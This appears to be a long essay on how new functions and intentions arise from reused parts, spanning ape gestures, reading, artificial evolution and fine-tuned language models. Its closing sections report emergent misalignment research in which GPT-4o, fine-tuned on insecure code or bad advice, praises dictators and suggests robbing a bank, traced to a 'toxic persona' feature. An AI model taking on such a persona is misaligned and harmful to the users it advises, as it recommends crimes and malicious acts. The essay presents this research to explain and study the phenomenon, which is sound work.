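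Much of Hills's evidence is about persistence, but an animal can persist in an action without pursuing a goal. There is fairly strong evidence that an old dopamine mechanism now helps to sustain goal-directed action. It is much less certain that goals themselves came from this mechanism, because that claim requires an account of how animals came to represent an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Hills suggests that the mechanism first responded to food, then to cues that predicted food, and finally to the mere expectation of food. The step from food to cues is well supported in living mammals. But an animal can react to a cue as it would to food without acting in order to get food, and the comparison across species doesn't show when the ability to act for that purpose appeared.

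### From movements to signals

An old movement can also become a way to influence another animal. Researchers who study animal behaviour call the incomplete start of an action an "intention movement". The name is misleading, since the term means only that the rest of the action usually follows, not that the animal intends anything.

A wolf's snarl is the standard example of ritualisation, the process by which selection turns a movement into a signal over many generations. *Gestural acquisition in great apes* explains how the snarl may have evolved. A wolf has to draw back its lips before it bites, so wolves that noticed this early could get out of the way. Once others reacted to the lips alone, a wolf could drive off a rival without biting.

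This account is a reconstruction, but it is plausible because drawing back the lips is useful for biting. If it is right, natural selection gave an old movement a new function. On Millikan's theory, the movement also acquired a meaning, as the vervets' alarm calls did, even if no wolf intends to warn its rival.

Great apes seem to gesture on purpose. They use dozens of gestures to ask for things like food, grooming, sex and rides, and when a gesture doesn't work they often repeat it or try another. Michael Tomasello, Josep Call and others proposed that apes develop many of these gestures by ritualisation within a single lifetime. For example, an infant that wants a ride climbs onto its mother's back. After many rides, she starts to lower her back as soon as the infant touches it. The infant comes to expect this and eventually just touches her back and waits, so the touch that used to begin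 the climb is now a request.

Halina and colleagues looked for evidence of this in ten pairs of captive bonobo mothers and infants. Only the infants in one group asked for a ride by spreading their legs, and they also started rides from a hanging position more often than the others did. An infant that gets on from above wraps its legs around its mother, so the gesture fits the group's habits. But Perlman (2026) points out in *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* that the result would be the same if the infants were representing the action they wanted.

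Richard Byrne and colleagues argue in *Great ape gestures* that apes are born with their gestures. They report that chimpanzees use 66 types and gorillas 102, and that all the great apes share 36, although an ape is physically able to make over a thousand. Gestures that at first seemed unique to one animal usually turned up in others after longer observation. The researchers therefore think that ape gestures mostly evolved over generations, as the snarl did.

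Catherine Hobaiter and Byrne also compared a begging gesture with the act of taking food and found that the two differed in details such as the angle of the palm and the position of the fingers. In *Thirty years of great ape gestures*, Tomasello and Call call this analysis curious, because Hobaiter and Byrne had picked the gesture for its basic similarity to the action. The reply seems fair, because a hand that no longer has to grasp anything needn't keep the exact grip.

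In *The origin of great ape gestural forms*, Graham, Rossano and Moore (2024) reject both explanations. Apes have similar bodies and do similar things with them, so they could invent the same gestures independently and understand each other without any history of ritualisation. An ape that holds its hand under another's mouth looks as if it is starting to take food, and an ape that turns its shoulder towards a companion shows where it wants grooming. Graham and colleagues call such gestures exaptations, because selection shaped the bodies and actions but not their use as signals.

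This explains the wide overlap between species without assuming that they inherit a large repertoire. It also makes the testable prediction that young apes should be able to ask for something they have never done with anyone, such as sex, because they can use and recognise the relevant movements without practising them with another ape. Graham and colleagues accept that apes learn some gestures, and that a few may come from ritualisation between two individuals.

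Gestures that only one individual or pair uses are a good test of whether a repertoire is inherited, since an inherited one shouldn't contain any. *Idiosyncratic gesture use in a mother-infant dyad in chimpanzees* (van Boekholt, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports a case that comes close, from a wild community at Ngogo in Uganda. A young female called Lindsay often put her hand over one of her mother's eyes. Her mother, Beryl, had lost her left eye, and Lindsay covered the working right eye first in 15 of 21 filmed interactions.

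| What van Boekholt and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Interactions filmed in 12 mother–infant pairs | 1,203 |
| Interactions with a hand over the mother's eye | 24 |
| Of these, between Lindsay and Beryl | 21 |
| Lindsay's filmed uses that came with starting or resuming travel together | 15 of 21 |
| Times Lindsay tried again or tried something else, when Beryl did not do what she seemed to want at once | 7 of 13 |

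In one episode, Lindsay climbed onto Beryl's back and covered one of Beryl's eyes. Beryl turned her head away, so Lindsay covered both eyes. Later, Lindsay walked off, whimpered and held out a hand until Beryl came to her. This is strong evidence that Lindsay wanted to be carried and was trying different ways to achieve it.

The origin of the gesture is less certain. Three other infants each covered a mother's eye once, so the movement was not unique to Lindsay. She first did it at three and a half years old, when it led to nothing twice and to play once. She used it for travel only from about four and a half. That fits Simone Pika and Marlen Fröhlich's proposal that a mother and infant can settle on a meaning for a movement that had none, rather than turning a useful action into a gesture by shortening it. But more than a year went unfilmed between the early and later uses, so nobody saw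 how the change happened.

Perlman doubts that any account on which gestures become fixed signals can explain how much they vary. For example, a gorilla mother in a zoo gently pushed her infant in the direction she wanted him to go, and pushed harder when he was stubborn or the situation was urgent. Perlman concludes that apes' gestures are truly iconic, meaning that the action an ape has in mind shapes its gesture. Graham and colleagues don't go this far because they doubt that apes are aware of the resemblance between gesture and action. Perlman replies that people also gesture without thinking about how their hands resemble what they mean. In experiments, though, chimpanzees and bonobos have mostly failed to use or understand iconic gestures with humans, so their ability may depend heavily on familiar situations.

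Whichever account is right, the gestures use older movements and body parts and now serve intentions, but they don't explain where those intentions came from, because an infant wants to be carried before it has a gesture for asking. Gesturing might add only one new intention, which is to let someone else know what one wants. Graham and colleagues think apes have this intention in a simple form, while Tomasello thinks only humans have it.

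### Reading with an older visual system

Evolution can't have produced a part of the brain for reading, because writing is only about 5,400 years old and until recently most people couldn't read. Yet written words activate nearly the same small area of the left visual cortex in people who read very different scripts. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen argue in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007) that reading takes over cortex that evolved to recognise objects and was already good at telling small shapes apart.

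In monkeys, which can't read, some cells in the corresponding part of the brain respond to simple shapes such as a T. In natural scenes, a T often marks where one object partly hides another. Writing systems use many such shapes, perhaps because people settled on letters that their visual systems could already recognise easily. Many children also seem to confuse "b" with "d" because of a tendency older than reading, which is to treat mirror images as the same. This tendency helps an animal recognise a predator whether it faces left or right.

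Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*. They scanned 63 adults, including some who had never learned to read and some who had learned only as adults. In better readers, this area responded more strongly to written words and slightly less to faces. In *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development* (2021), Marisa Nordt and colleagues followed children over several years. As some areas became more responsive to words, responses to pictures of limbs declined in the same part of the brain. This is more direct evidence that cortex with another function can come to respond to words instead.

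In *The Myth of the Visual Word Form Area* (2003), Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin objected that the visual word form area also responds during tasks without written words, such as naming pictures. It also responds when blind people read Braille by touch. The area may therefore have originally connected shapes, seen or felt, with language. That would change the account of what reading reuses, but it wouldn't mean that reading has an area of its own.

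Reading is the clearest of these cases of reuse, because writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a brain area for reading it. The area that reading uses also helps people carry out their intentions, as when the woman checks the time on her appointment card, but it doesn't give her the intention to go. Reading makes new intentions possible, such as intending to write a letter, but people acquire these from others who already read and write. So reading is poor evidence for claim (a), though good evidence for claim (b).

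In *Neural Reuse* (2010), Michael Anderson argues that the brain routinely uses old circuits for new purposes while keeping their old uses, both in evolution and in learning. He compared many brain-imaging experiments and found that a typical region of the cortex was active in many kinds of task, some as different as vision, movement and language. More recently evolved abilities, such as language, also seemed to draw on more widely scattered regions. He takes this as a sign that these abilities combine parts that already existed.

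The philosopher Colin Klein replied that a region can be active during a task without contributing to it, because activity spreads along the brain's connections. Brain scans are also coarse. A spot that lights up in two tasks contains a great many nerve cells, and each task may use different ones. Even if both tasks use the same cells, those cells may have served both uses from the beginning. Anderson's evidence makes widespread sharing plausible, but showing that a shared part is *reused* also requires knowing which use came first. The date of the first writing settles this for reading, but nobody has a comparable date for planning and intending.

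## Functions that nobody designed in artificial evolution

Nobody watched planning evolve in animals, and brains leave almost no record of what their parts used to do. Artificial evolution avoids this problem because a computer can store every ancestor. Researchers start with a population of programs, circuits or simulated robots and copy the more successful ones more often, with random changes. They usually define success with a formula called the fitness measure. To find out whether a new ability came from old parts, they can then trace the line of descent, disable a part and see what stops working.

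### A logic function built from simpler ones

Avida is a software world in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processing time. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program. Of its 50 instructions, 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing.

The researchers rewarded nine logic functions that the first program couldn't perform. A program that performed one ran faster, so it reproduced faster. The simplest functions doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and gives 1 wherever they match and 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one logic instruction, "nand", which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five nand operations, coordinated with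 other instructions.

| Functions that earned extra speed | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it, even though they tried more variants on average than the populations also rewarded for simpler functions (about 21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was necessary, since EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one or two the researchers left unrewarded.

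In one successful population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the function EQU first appeared at the 111th genetic change in the line of descent, in a program with 60 instructions. They disabled each instruction in turn and found that 35 were necessary for EQU, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler functions. The original program had lacked 27 of the 35, and 26 of those appeared before any ancestor could perform EQU. Unlike brain scans, which can suggest that two abilities share a part, the record of descent also shows which ability came first.

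The mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged version, but the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The damaged version was still present because selection had not yet eliminated it, not because it would lead to EQU.

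EQU was a new ability made largely from old parts. Like the bacterium's new way to digest sugar, it had no selected function when it first appeared. It gained one in later programs, because selection eliminated mutants that lost the ability.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer to doubts that evolution can build complex features. But although nobody had written a way to perform EQU, the researchers had put it and the eight simpler functions on their list of rewards, so the answer doesn't explain where the purposes came from.

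### An oscillator that became a radio

Paul Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell used only ten transistors, plugged into a board of programmable switches. A computer evolved the switch settings and tested each circuit on the real board. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, give the fitness measure, which in words is roughly:

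score = amplitude + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (target frequency − distance from target)

The amplitude is the strength of the output, and k is a constant. The ratio of frequencies is 1 when the frequency never changes, so it rewards steadiness. At 60 Hz or below, only amplitude counted, so that the circuits would gain nothing from the 50 Hz frequency of hum from British mains electricity. Layzell rewarded amplitude even if the output was only noise, because transistors are extremely unlikely to start oscillating by chance and selection would otherwise have had nothing to select.

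Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and the signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The circuits used the metal tracks printed on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, as an aerial.

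The evidence for this explanation is partly indirect. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone put a hand near the board. This confirms that their inputs were sensitive enough for a radio, but it doesn't confirm that the signals came from the PCs.

The board's designer put the tracks there to connect components. Every circuit in every generation used the same board, so selection acted only on the switch settings, which each generation inherited from the last. The tracks are therefore like the black heron's wings, which an inherited pattern of control puts to a new use. If earlier settings survived because they connected the tracks as an aerial, then connecting them that way is the settings' selected function. The tracks have only a role function, which is receiving the signal.

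Bird and Layzell call the circuit "epistemically autonomous" because the experimenter didn't choose which events around it would affect it. They argue that this could hardly happen in a simulation, where a programmer must specify everything that can affect a sensor. Some of the real oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The circuits in this experiment evolved a new sensitivity and a function, but no signal with content. They survived because their output was strong and looked steady, and no part of them used that output as information about the PCs. The only candidate for a consumer in Millikan's sense was the scoring equipment, and its scores did not depend on where the signal came from.

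### Robots that signal by moving

Signals between animals are a better place to look for content, but their origin is puzzling because a signal and the response to it are each useless without the other. The account of the wolf's snarl solves this by starting from a movement that was already useful for biting. Most computer models had avoided the problem by giving simulated animals a channel used only for signals.

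Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, gave his simulated robots only two wheels and eight infrared sensors, with a range of just under 5 cm. Two robots had ten seconds to move 25 cm together without colliding or losing contact. Because the robots were round, neither could sense which way the other was facing. The fitness measure rewarded the distance covered by the midpoint between them and penalised collisions and gaps beyond sensor range, but it included no reward for signalling.

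After 2,000 generations, 27 of the 30 runs had solved the task, in each case with one robot leading and the other following. Quinn traced how this came about in one run:

- For about the first 50 generations, the successful robots just drove straight ahead and soon lost each other.
- By generation 100, they had begun to stop or turn when something was close. Two robots that met head-on therefore got stuck, edging back and forth.
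- By generation 110, some robots backed away after another had stayed close for a while. The other robot, no longer blocked, drove forward again and so followed.
- Until about generation 370, the population consisted of leaders and followers, and only mixed pairs could escape from a deadlock.
- The finished behaviour, in which any robot could take either role, took about another 1,000 generations.

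In the finished behaviour, both robots start by turning anticlockwise. The first to line up with its partner moves very close and rocks back and forth. If the partner detects this while still turning, it backs away and leads. A robot that lines up without having detected rocking rocks back and forth itself, then follows.

Quinn confirmed this by analysing the network that controls each robot, which needs only two sensors and four artificial neurons. One neuron fires if the side sensor stays at or near its maximum for three time steps, and this makes the robot reverse. The signal and the response therefore both evolved from driving forward and avoiding collisions, which were useful before the robots communicated.

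Arranz, Noble and Silverman (2011), in *The origins of communication revisited*, repeated the experiment with different sensors and with simple if-then rules instead of neural networks. Very similar behaviour evolved, so Quinn's result doesn't depend on the details of his robots. But they doubted that the behaviour was communication. They give the example of picking up a friend by car. If the driver honks three times and the friend comes out in response, they have communicated. If the driver circles the block until the friend sees the car and comes out, they have coordinated without a signal, and the robots might be more like this second case.

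Arranz and colleagues took their criteria for signalling from Millikan. The rocking should vary systematically with what it is about, as the honeybee's dance varies with the direction of flowers, and selection should have shaped both the movement and the response to carry that information. They looked for signs that selection had exaggerated the rocking to make it clearer, and reran the experiment with noisy sensors and with one or two bits of memory. Memory improved performance, and in a few runs the robots took two steps forward and back instead of one, but there was no general trend. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was "at best a borderline case" of signalling.

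In Quinn's experiment, once some robots backed away from a close partner, others evolved ways of making that response more likely, so selection acted on both the response and the behaviour that prompted it. A robot rocks when it has lined up first and is ready to follow, and its partner's backing away helps only if the robot then follows. On Millikan's approach, rocking could therefore mean something like "I'm ready to follow, so lead", and it would be false if the robot then stayed where it was. This content is very simple, as is that of a vervet's alarm call.

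*Evolution of Signalling in a Group of Robots* reports another simulation in which signalling evolved although the fitness measure did not explicitly favour it. Neither experiment gives a reason to think the robots intended to tell each other anything.

### Equally fit networks with different wiring

In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks what it takes for an evolved system to have goals. Her simulated creatures, called animats, move left or right under falling blocks. Their fitness depends on catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. Each animat has up to two sensors, two motors and four elements in between, and evolution starts with no connections between these parts. Within 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations evolved animats with perfect scores.

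Albantakis compares two of these perfect animats. In one, signals pass only forward, from the sensors through the inner elements to the motors. In the other, two inner elements also affect each other. She compares them using Φ, a measure from integrated information theory, which is a contested theory of consciousness. Φ is roughly the least information about a system's own past and future states that would be lost by cutting the system in two. It is zero for the forward-only network, because some part of that network is always unaffected by the rest. The two elements that affect each other have a Φ above zero, so she counts them as a causally autonomous entity and the forward-only network as "a cascade of switches".

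Both animats behave as if they were trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis notes that this description fits their behaviour perfectly because it restates the rule she used to select them. She argues that the appearance of intention comes from the observer. The animats' inner elements could hold very little information about the blocks, and she thinks even the integrated animat is far from having goals of its own.

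The comparison is good evidence that perfect performance doesn't reveal what is inside a system, as Okasha argued about behaviour in general. It is weaker evidence that goals require integration. Six of the 13 perfect animats had feedback connections, so feedback gave no obvious advantage in this task, although more integrated networks did evolve when Albantakis and her colleagues made the task harder. But Φ measures how strongly parts constrain each other, which doesn't determine what their states are about. Two switches connected in a loop could have a Φ above zero without representing anything. A theory based on selected functions might even give the two animats' states the same content, since selection kept both networks for the same effect.

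So the function that emerged, sorting blocks, was one that Albantakis had specified. The animats may have inner states that are about blocks, but neither fitness nor Φ is enough to establish this.

### A barrier that no ant plans

In *From simple rules to quasi intentionality*, Sarosiek (2025) describes a property weaker than intention. She calls a group's behaviour quasi-intentional if it anticipates disturbances, adapts to them and retains what worked, even though no member represents a goal. Her example is the ant *Camponotus barbaricus*, whose workers build barriers out of pine needles.

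Her simulation involves no evolution, because she wrote the rules herself. Ten ants start on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, and more appear when there is enough food. Each ant can detect only what is within three cells. An ant carrying a needle drops it with a probability of

0.1 + 0.4 × (needles nearby ÷ highest number so far)²

Ants are more likely to drop needles where there are already many. A place becomes 1.2 times as attractive after every ten time steps that needles stay there. Every 500 steps, a disturbance halves the structure everywhere.

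| Quality | What Sarosiek measured over 300 runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Building activity before a disturbance | 0.492 on average, below the threshold she had set for a strong effect |
| Adaptation | How long needles had stayed in place | A score of 790 in early cycles and 7,086 in late ones |
| Retention | Overlap between the structure before and after a disturbance | 0.80 on average, and above 0.7 in 73% of runs |

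The results for adaptation and retention look stronger than they are. The stability score comes from a counter that rises while a needle stays in place, so it tends to be higher late in a run even if the ants' building never improves. The disturbance also weakens every part of the structure equally instead of removing some parts, so some of the overlap afterwards may come from structure that never disappeared. The result for anticipation is weak by Sarosiek's own standard, and the ants have no information about when a disturbance is coming.

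Sarosiek acknowledges that the standard of stability comes from the rules she wrote, that she hasn't fitted the model to measurements of real ants, and that "quasi-intentionality" might be another name for ordinary self-organisation. The model still shows that a lasting structure can arise when no ant has a plan for it. This is weak emergence, since the rules explain the barrier completely, and it gives no reason to say that the colony intends to build one. She proposes, but didn't run, a test that removes the attractiveness of stable places, which would at least show how much of the pattern depends on it.

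### Whether the purpose is the experimenter's

A sceptic can object that any purpose in the results belongs to the people who wrote the fitness measures, and that observers read in anything else that looks like a goal. This objection is right about the animats' apparent goal. It is partly right about EQU, because the researchers chose to reward that function but did not design the programs that performed it.

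The radio is much harder to explain by Layzell's intentions. He wanted an oscillator, but his measure also rewarded strong noise, and some circuits picked up radio signals. He didn't intend to make a receiver, and his formula didn't specify one. If the function of the switch settings were whatever Layzell wanted, it would be to oscillate, which wouldn't explain why the computer kept settings that connected an aerial.

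Receiving radio signals was a function even though it was only a means to a high score on a measure Layzell had chosen. Filtering blood is likewise only a means to surviving and leaving offspring, and it is still the kidney's function. The score explains why selection favoured anything at all, but we can't explain why it favoured these particular settings without mentioning the radio signals. Similarly, Quinn's measure explains why robots that stayed together did well, but not why rocking back and forth came to control which one led.

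There are other such cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs behaved unexpectedly or exploited unnoticed bugs. People submitted these stories because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such results are.

Some experiments do not score programs on a task. In Tierra, a software world made by the biologist Thomas Ray, programs competed only for processor time and memory. Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand, but its descendants evolved parasitism and symbiosis, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts.

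In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues let random programs run together and alter each other, with no fitness measure and no self-copying program to start from. Self-copying programs tended to arise. This didn't happen in every programming language they tried, so the design of the artificial world still matters.

A later check by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) makes the appearance of the first self-copying program in *BFF* look less remarkable. They counted how many programs they had to test before finding one. It took about 5 million on average when programs interacted, about 29 million when programs were picked completely at random, and only about 450,000 when half of the random symbols were made working instructions. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-copying program, but such programs can't spread without it. This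 is consistent with claim (a), because chance can produce the first copier and selection can then give its copying routine a function.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) put tasks back into such a world in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. Programs of 32 bytes got more chances to interact if they could evaluate a polynomial, but they still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left space for code that evaluated polynomials. Because these later copiers survived mutations better, they would have taken over even without tasks, though more slowly. The spare space therefore seems to have begun as a by-product of better copying, a good example of Gould and Vrba's second route to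 a new use.

As in Avida, hard tasks depended on simpler ones. Populations working in isolation on a single complex polynomial consistently failed, even when the researchers rewarded partial progress. Populations with different tasks succeeded when programs from different populations occasionally interacted, because solutions to simple polynomials could serve as starting points for harder ones. People still chose the polynomials, so the objection to EQU also applies to these task-solving functions, though not to the ways of copying.

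The sceptic's other point, that observers supply the aims, is stronger for intentions than for functions. The record of a lineage can show why selection kept a set of switches, whether or not anyone finds the circuit purposeful, but no such record shows that Quinn's robots want to travel 25 cm together. Their networks don't change during a trial and the robots never receive their scores, so if Quinn had stopped rewarding distance, each robot would have gone on rocking, reversing and following exactly as before. A rat, by contrast, can press the lever less once it has learned to dislike its food pellets.

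## What fine-tuning reuses in language models

In Avida, researchers could use a stored record of every ancestor to identify which parts of a program were older than its new ability. Engineers rarely have such a complete record for a language model, but they usually keep a copy of the network from before fine-tuning. Researchers can search that copy for the parts that a new behaviour depends on.

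### How researchers look for a reused part

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. One of the models discussed below has 5,120 of them per layer. A direction is a pattern across this list, in which some numbers rise together while others fall. One way to find the direction that goes with a behaviour is to compare averages:

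direction = average activations where the behaviour occurs − average activations overall

Researchers can then steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations while it writes:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting however much of it the activations contain at each step. If adding a direction makes a model apologise more and removing it stops the apologies, the direction probably helps produce them.

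Any large disturbance can change a network's output, so careful researchers also test random directions of the same size. To show *reuse*, they must also show that the direction existed in the network before fine-tuning. Ideally, they would also find out what it did then, but they seldom manage to.

### An old signal that now triggers backtracking

Reasoning models are language models fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They often stop partway, write a word like "Wait", and try a different approach, which researchers call backtracking.

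Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek had made from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They collected the reasoning model's answers to 300 problems and used another language model to mark where it backtracked. They then fed these answers to both the base model and the reasoning model, and computed a direction from each model's activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

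The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack much more often, and worked about as well as the reasoning model's own direction. The two were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. But neither direction made the base model backtrack, so the signal was present before it could trigger this behaviour.

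Ward and colleagues tried several other changes to the activations, including random noise and directions taken from ordinary steps of deduction. Noise had some effect, but much less than the backtracking direction. They also checked that this direction doesn't just make words like "wait" more probable. It seems to represent something more abstract, though they couldn't tell what. It is active through much of the text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. They conclude that they have found one part of the mechanism in one model.

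The base model's activations came from reading text that another model had written, so the direction might track signs that a writer is unsure, which would help to predict what comes next. If so, fine-tuning made this signal trigger the model's own change of course. Nobody has shown this, but it would resemble how vervets learn a new response to an existing signal, the pitch of a call.

### How much depends on the kind of training

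One reused direction doesn't show how much of a reasoning model's ability comes from its base model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to measure this in nine pairs of models. In four pairs, engineers had trained the reasoning model only by reinforcement learning. In another four, they had trained it to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. In the ninth, they had used imitation first, then reinforcement learning.

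The researchers first sorted each reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as carrying out a calculation. They did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations as a combination of a few directions, called features. For each kind of step, they then trained a direction that makes the base model take it. Finally, they combined the two models into a hybrid that writes one token at a time:

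1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which kind of step is due. The program adds the matching direction to the base model, and the base model writes the token.

The base model therefore does the writing, and the reasoning model only affects when it takes which step. The measure of success is how much of the reasoning model's advantage the hybrid recovers:

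share recovered = (hybrid's score − base model's score) ÷ (reasoning model's score − base model's score)

For example, one base model solved 71.5% of a set of school maths problems, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 93.4%. The hybrid solved 90.7%, so it recovered about 88% of the gain.

| How engineers made the reasoning model | Size (parameters) | Recovered on school maths | Recovered on harder maths (MATH500) |
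|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 94% | 60% |
| Imitation | 1.5 billion | −3% | 6% |
| Imitation | 32 billion | 32% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 32 billion | 29% | 14% |

Across their three sets of maths problems, Venhoff and colleagues report that the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from imitation. Based on their scores, the 11% seems to include the model trained both ways. The four models trained only by imitation average about 8%.

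Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works on answers the model already produces, so it mostly teaches the model when to use steps it can already take. Imitation trains a model to copy a teacher, which may take steps the base model can't.

The controls support this account. In the two pairs tested with random directions, the hybrid did worse than the base model alone. With the trained directions but a randomly chosen kind of step, the hybrid recovered only 20 to 28% of the gain, compared with about 77% normally. In the pairs with reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered only about 5 to 12% of tokens, so the directions can't simply have given the base model the answers.

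But the hybrid needs a finished reasoning model running beside it, so the result doesn't mean that a base model could reason this well by itself. It is also less certain that the base model already had every step, because the researchers trained the directions to reproduce the reasoning model's choice of words, whereas Ward and colleagues took theirs from the base model's ordinary activations. In the two larger models trained with reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered only 50 to 60% of the gain on harder maths. The researchers acknowledge that the low figures for imitation could also mean that their method failed to find steps that were there.

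Ward and colleagues studied a model that learned by imitation, one of those where the hybrid recovered nothing. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning seems to have built much of that model's machinery for reasoning, which uses a signal already present in the base model as one of its cues. This would also explain why the signal alone couldn't make the base model backtrack.

### Whether fine-tuning reorganises the whole network

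Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* that fine-tuning "globally reorganizes" what happens inside a model, which sounds like the opposite of reuse. They divided a model's written reasoning into sentences and assumed that the model is in one of a few hidden states at each sentence. They also assumed that the current state determines how the activations are likely to change and which state is likely to come next. They then estimated these states from the activations of four base models and their reasoning versions.

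In all four reasoning models, the order of the states was less random than in its base model. On a scale where 0 means every state is equally likely to come next, the base models scored between 0.39 and 0.55, and the reasoning models between 0.58 and 0.61. The difference remained when only problems that both models had solved were compared. Despite the paper's title, the states did not always become more persistent. The chance of staying in the same state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in one pair of models but fell slightly in another.

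Harrasse and colleagues measured how states follow one another, not whether the states themselves are new. A model could take the same steps in a better order, which is what Venhoff and colleagues think reinforcement learning teaches. Of the four reasoning models, three learned by imitation and one by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so Venhoff and colleagues would expect larger changes in them than in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Harrasse and colleagues themselves suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies structure that the base model already has.

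Reuse is therefore common in reasoning models, and its extent depends on the training. But backtracking and calculating are skills that serve any task, and a model could backtrack while planning a birthday party or a burglary. Like reading in humans, a reused skill can help to carry out an aim without being its source. Evidence about aims has to involve a *disposition*, a tendency to favour some outcomes over others.

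### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence about reused dispositions comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. In these experiments, a misaligned answer is roughly one that is malicious or recommends something illegal or unethical.

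How often misaligned answers appear depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they selected, but only 6% of the time on a longer list they fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code, this time presented as teaching material for a security course. Most of the general misbehaviour disappeared. In this context, the code no longer suggested a careless or malicious author.

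Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of emergent misalignment. The first is that the training data are evidence about what sort of person is writing, and the model adjusts a general picture of the author that it uses for every subject. The second is that changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect other behaviour. The security course result supports the first explanation, because under the second, nearly identical code should have had nearly the same effect on other behaviour.

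Nadaf's version of this comparison is less clear. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the code for a course, the opposite of the expected difference. He found that the first step of training moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers when the code was not for a course. But training on harmless conversations moved it even more, so this is weak support at best.

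### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change inside the model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice in every field produced emergent misalignment, while good advice in the same fields did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank.

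They then used a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 features that had become most active after the bad training, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding the strongest to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. In ordinary text, this feature is most active on the words of morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

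Wang and colleagues suggest how this could come about:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to write as many kinds of character, because the text it has to predict has many kinds of author and speaker.
2. Someone fine-tunes the model on bad advice about cars.
3. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of the bad advice, so it lowers the loss.
4. Training therefore strengthens that character.
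5. The character also tends to recommend crimes and praise dictators, so the model now does these things too.

If training can give functions to parts of a network, as selection does to organs, then the persona's function in the fine-tuned model is to produce bad advice about cars. Recommending bank robbery is a side effect, like the sound of a heartbeat, because training did not strengthen the persona for doing that.

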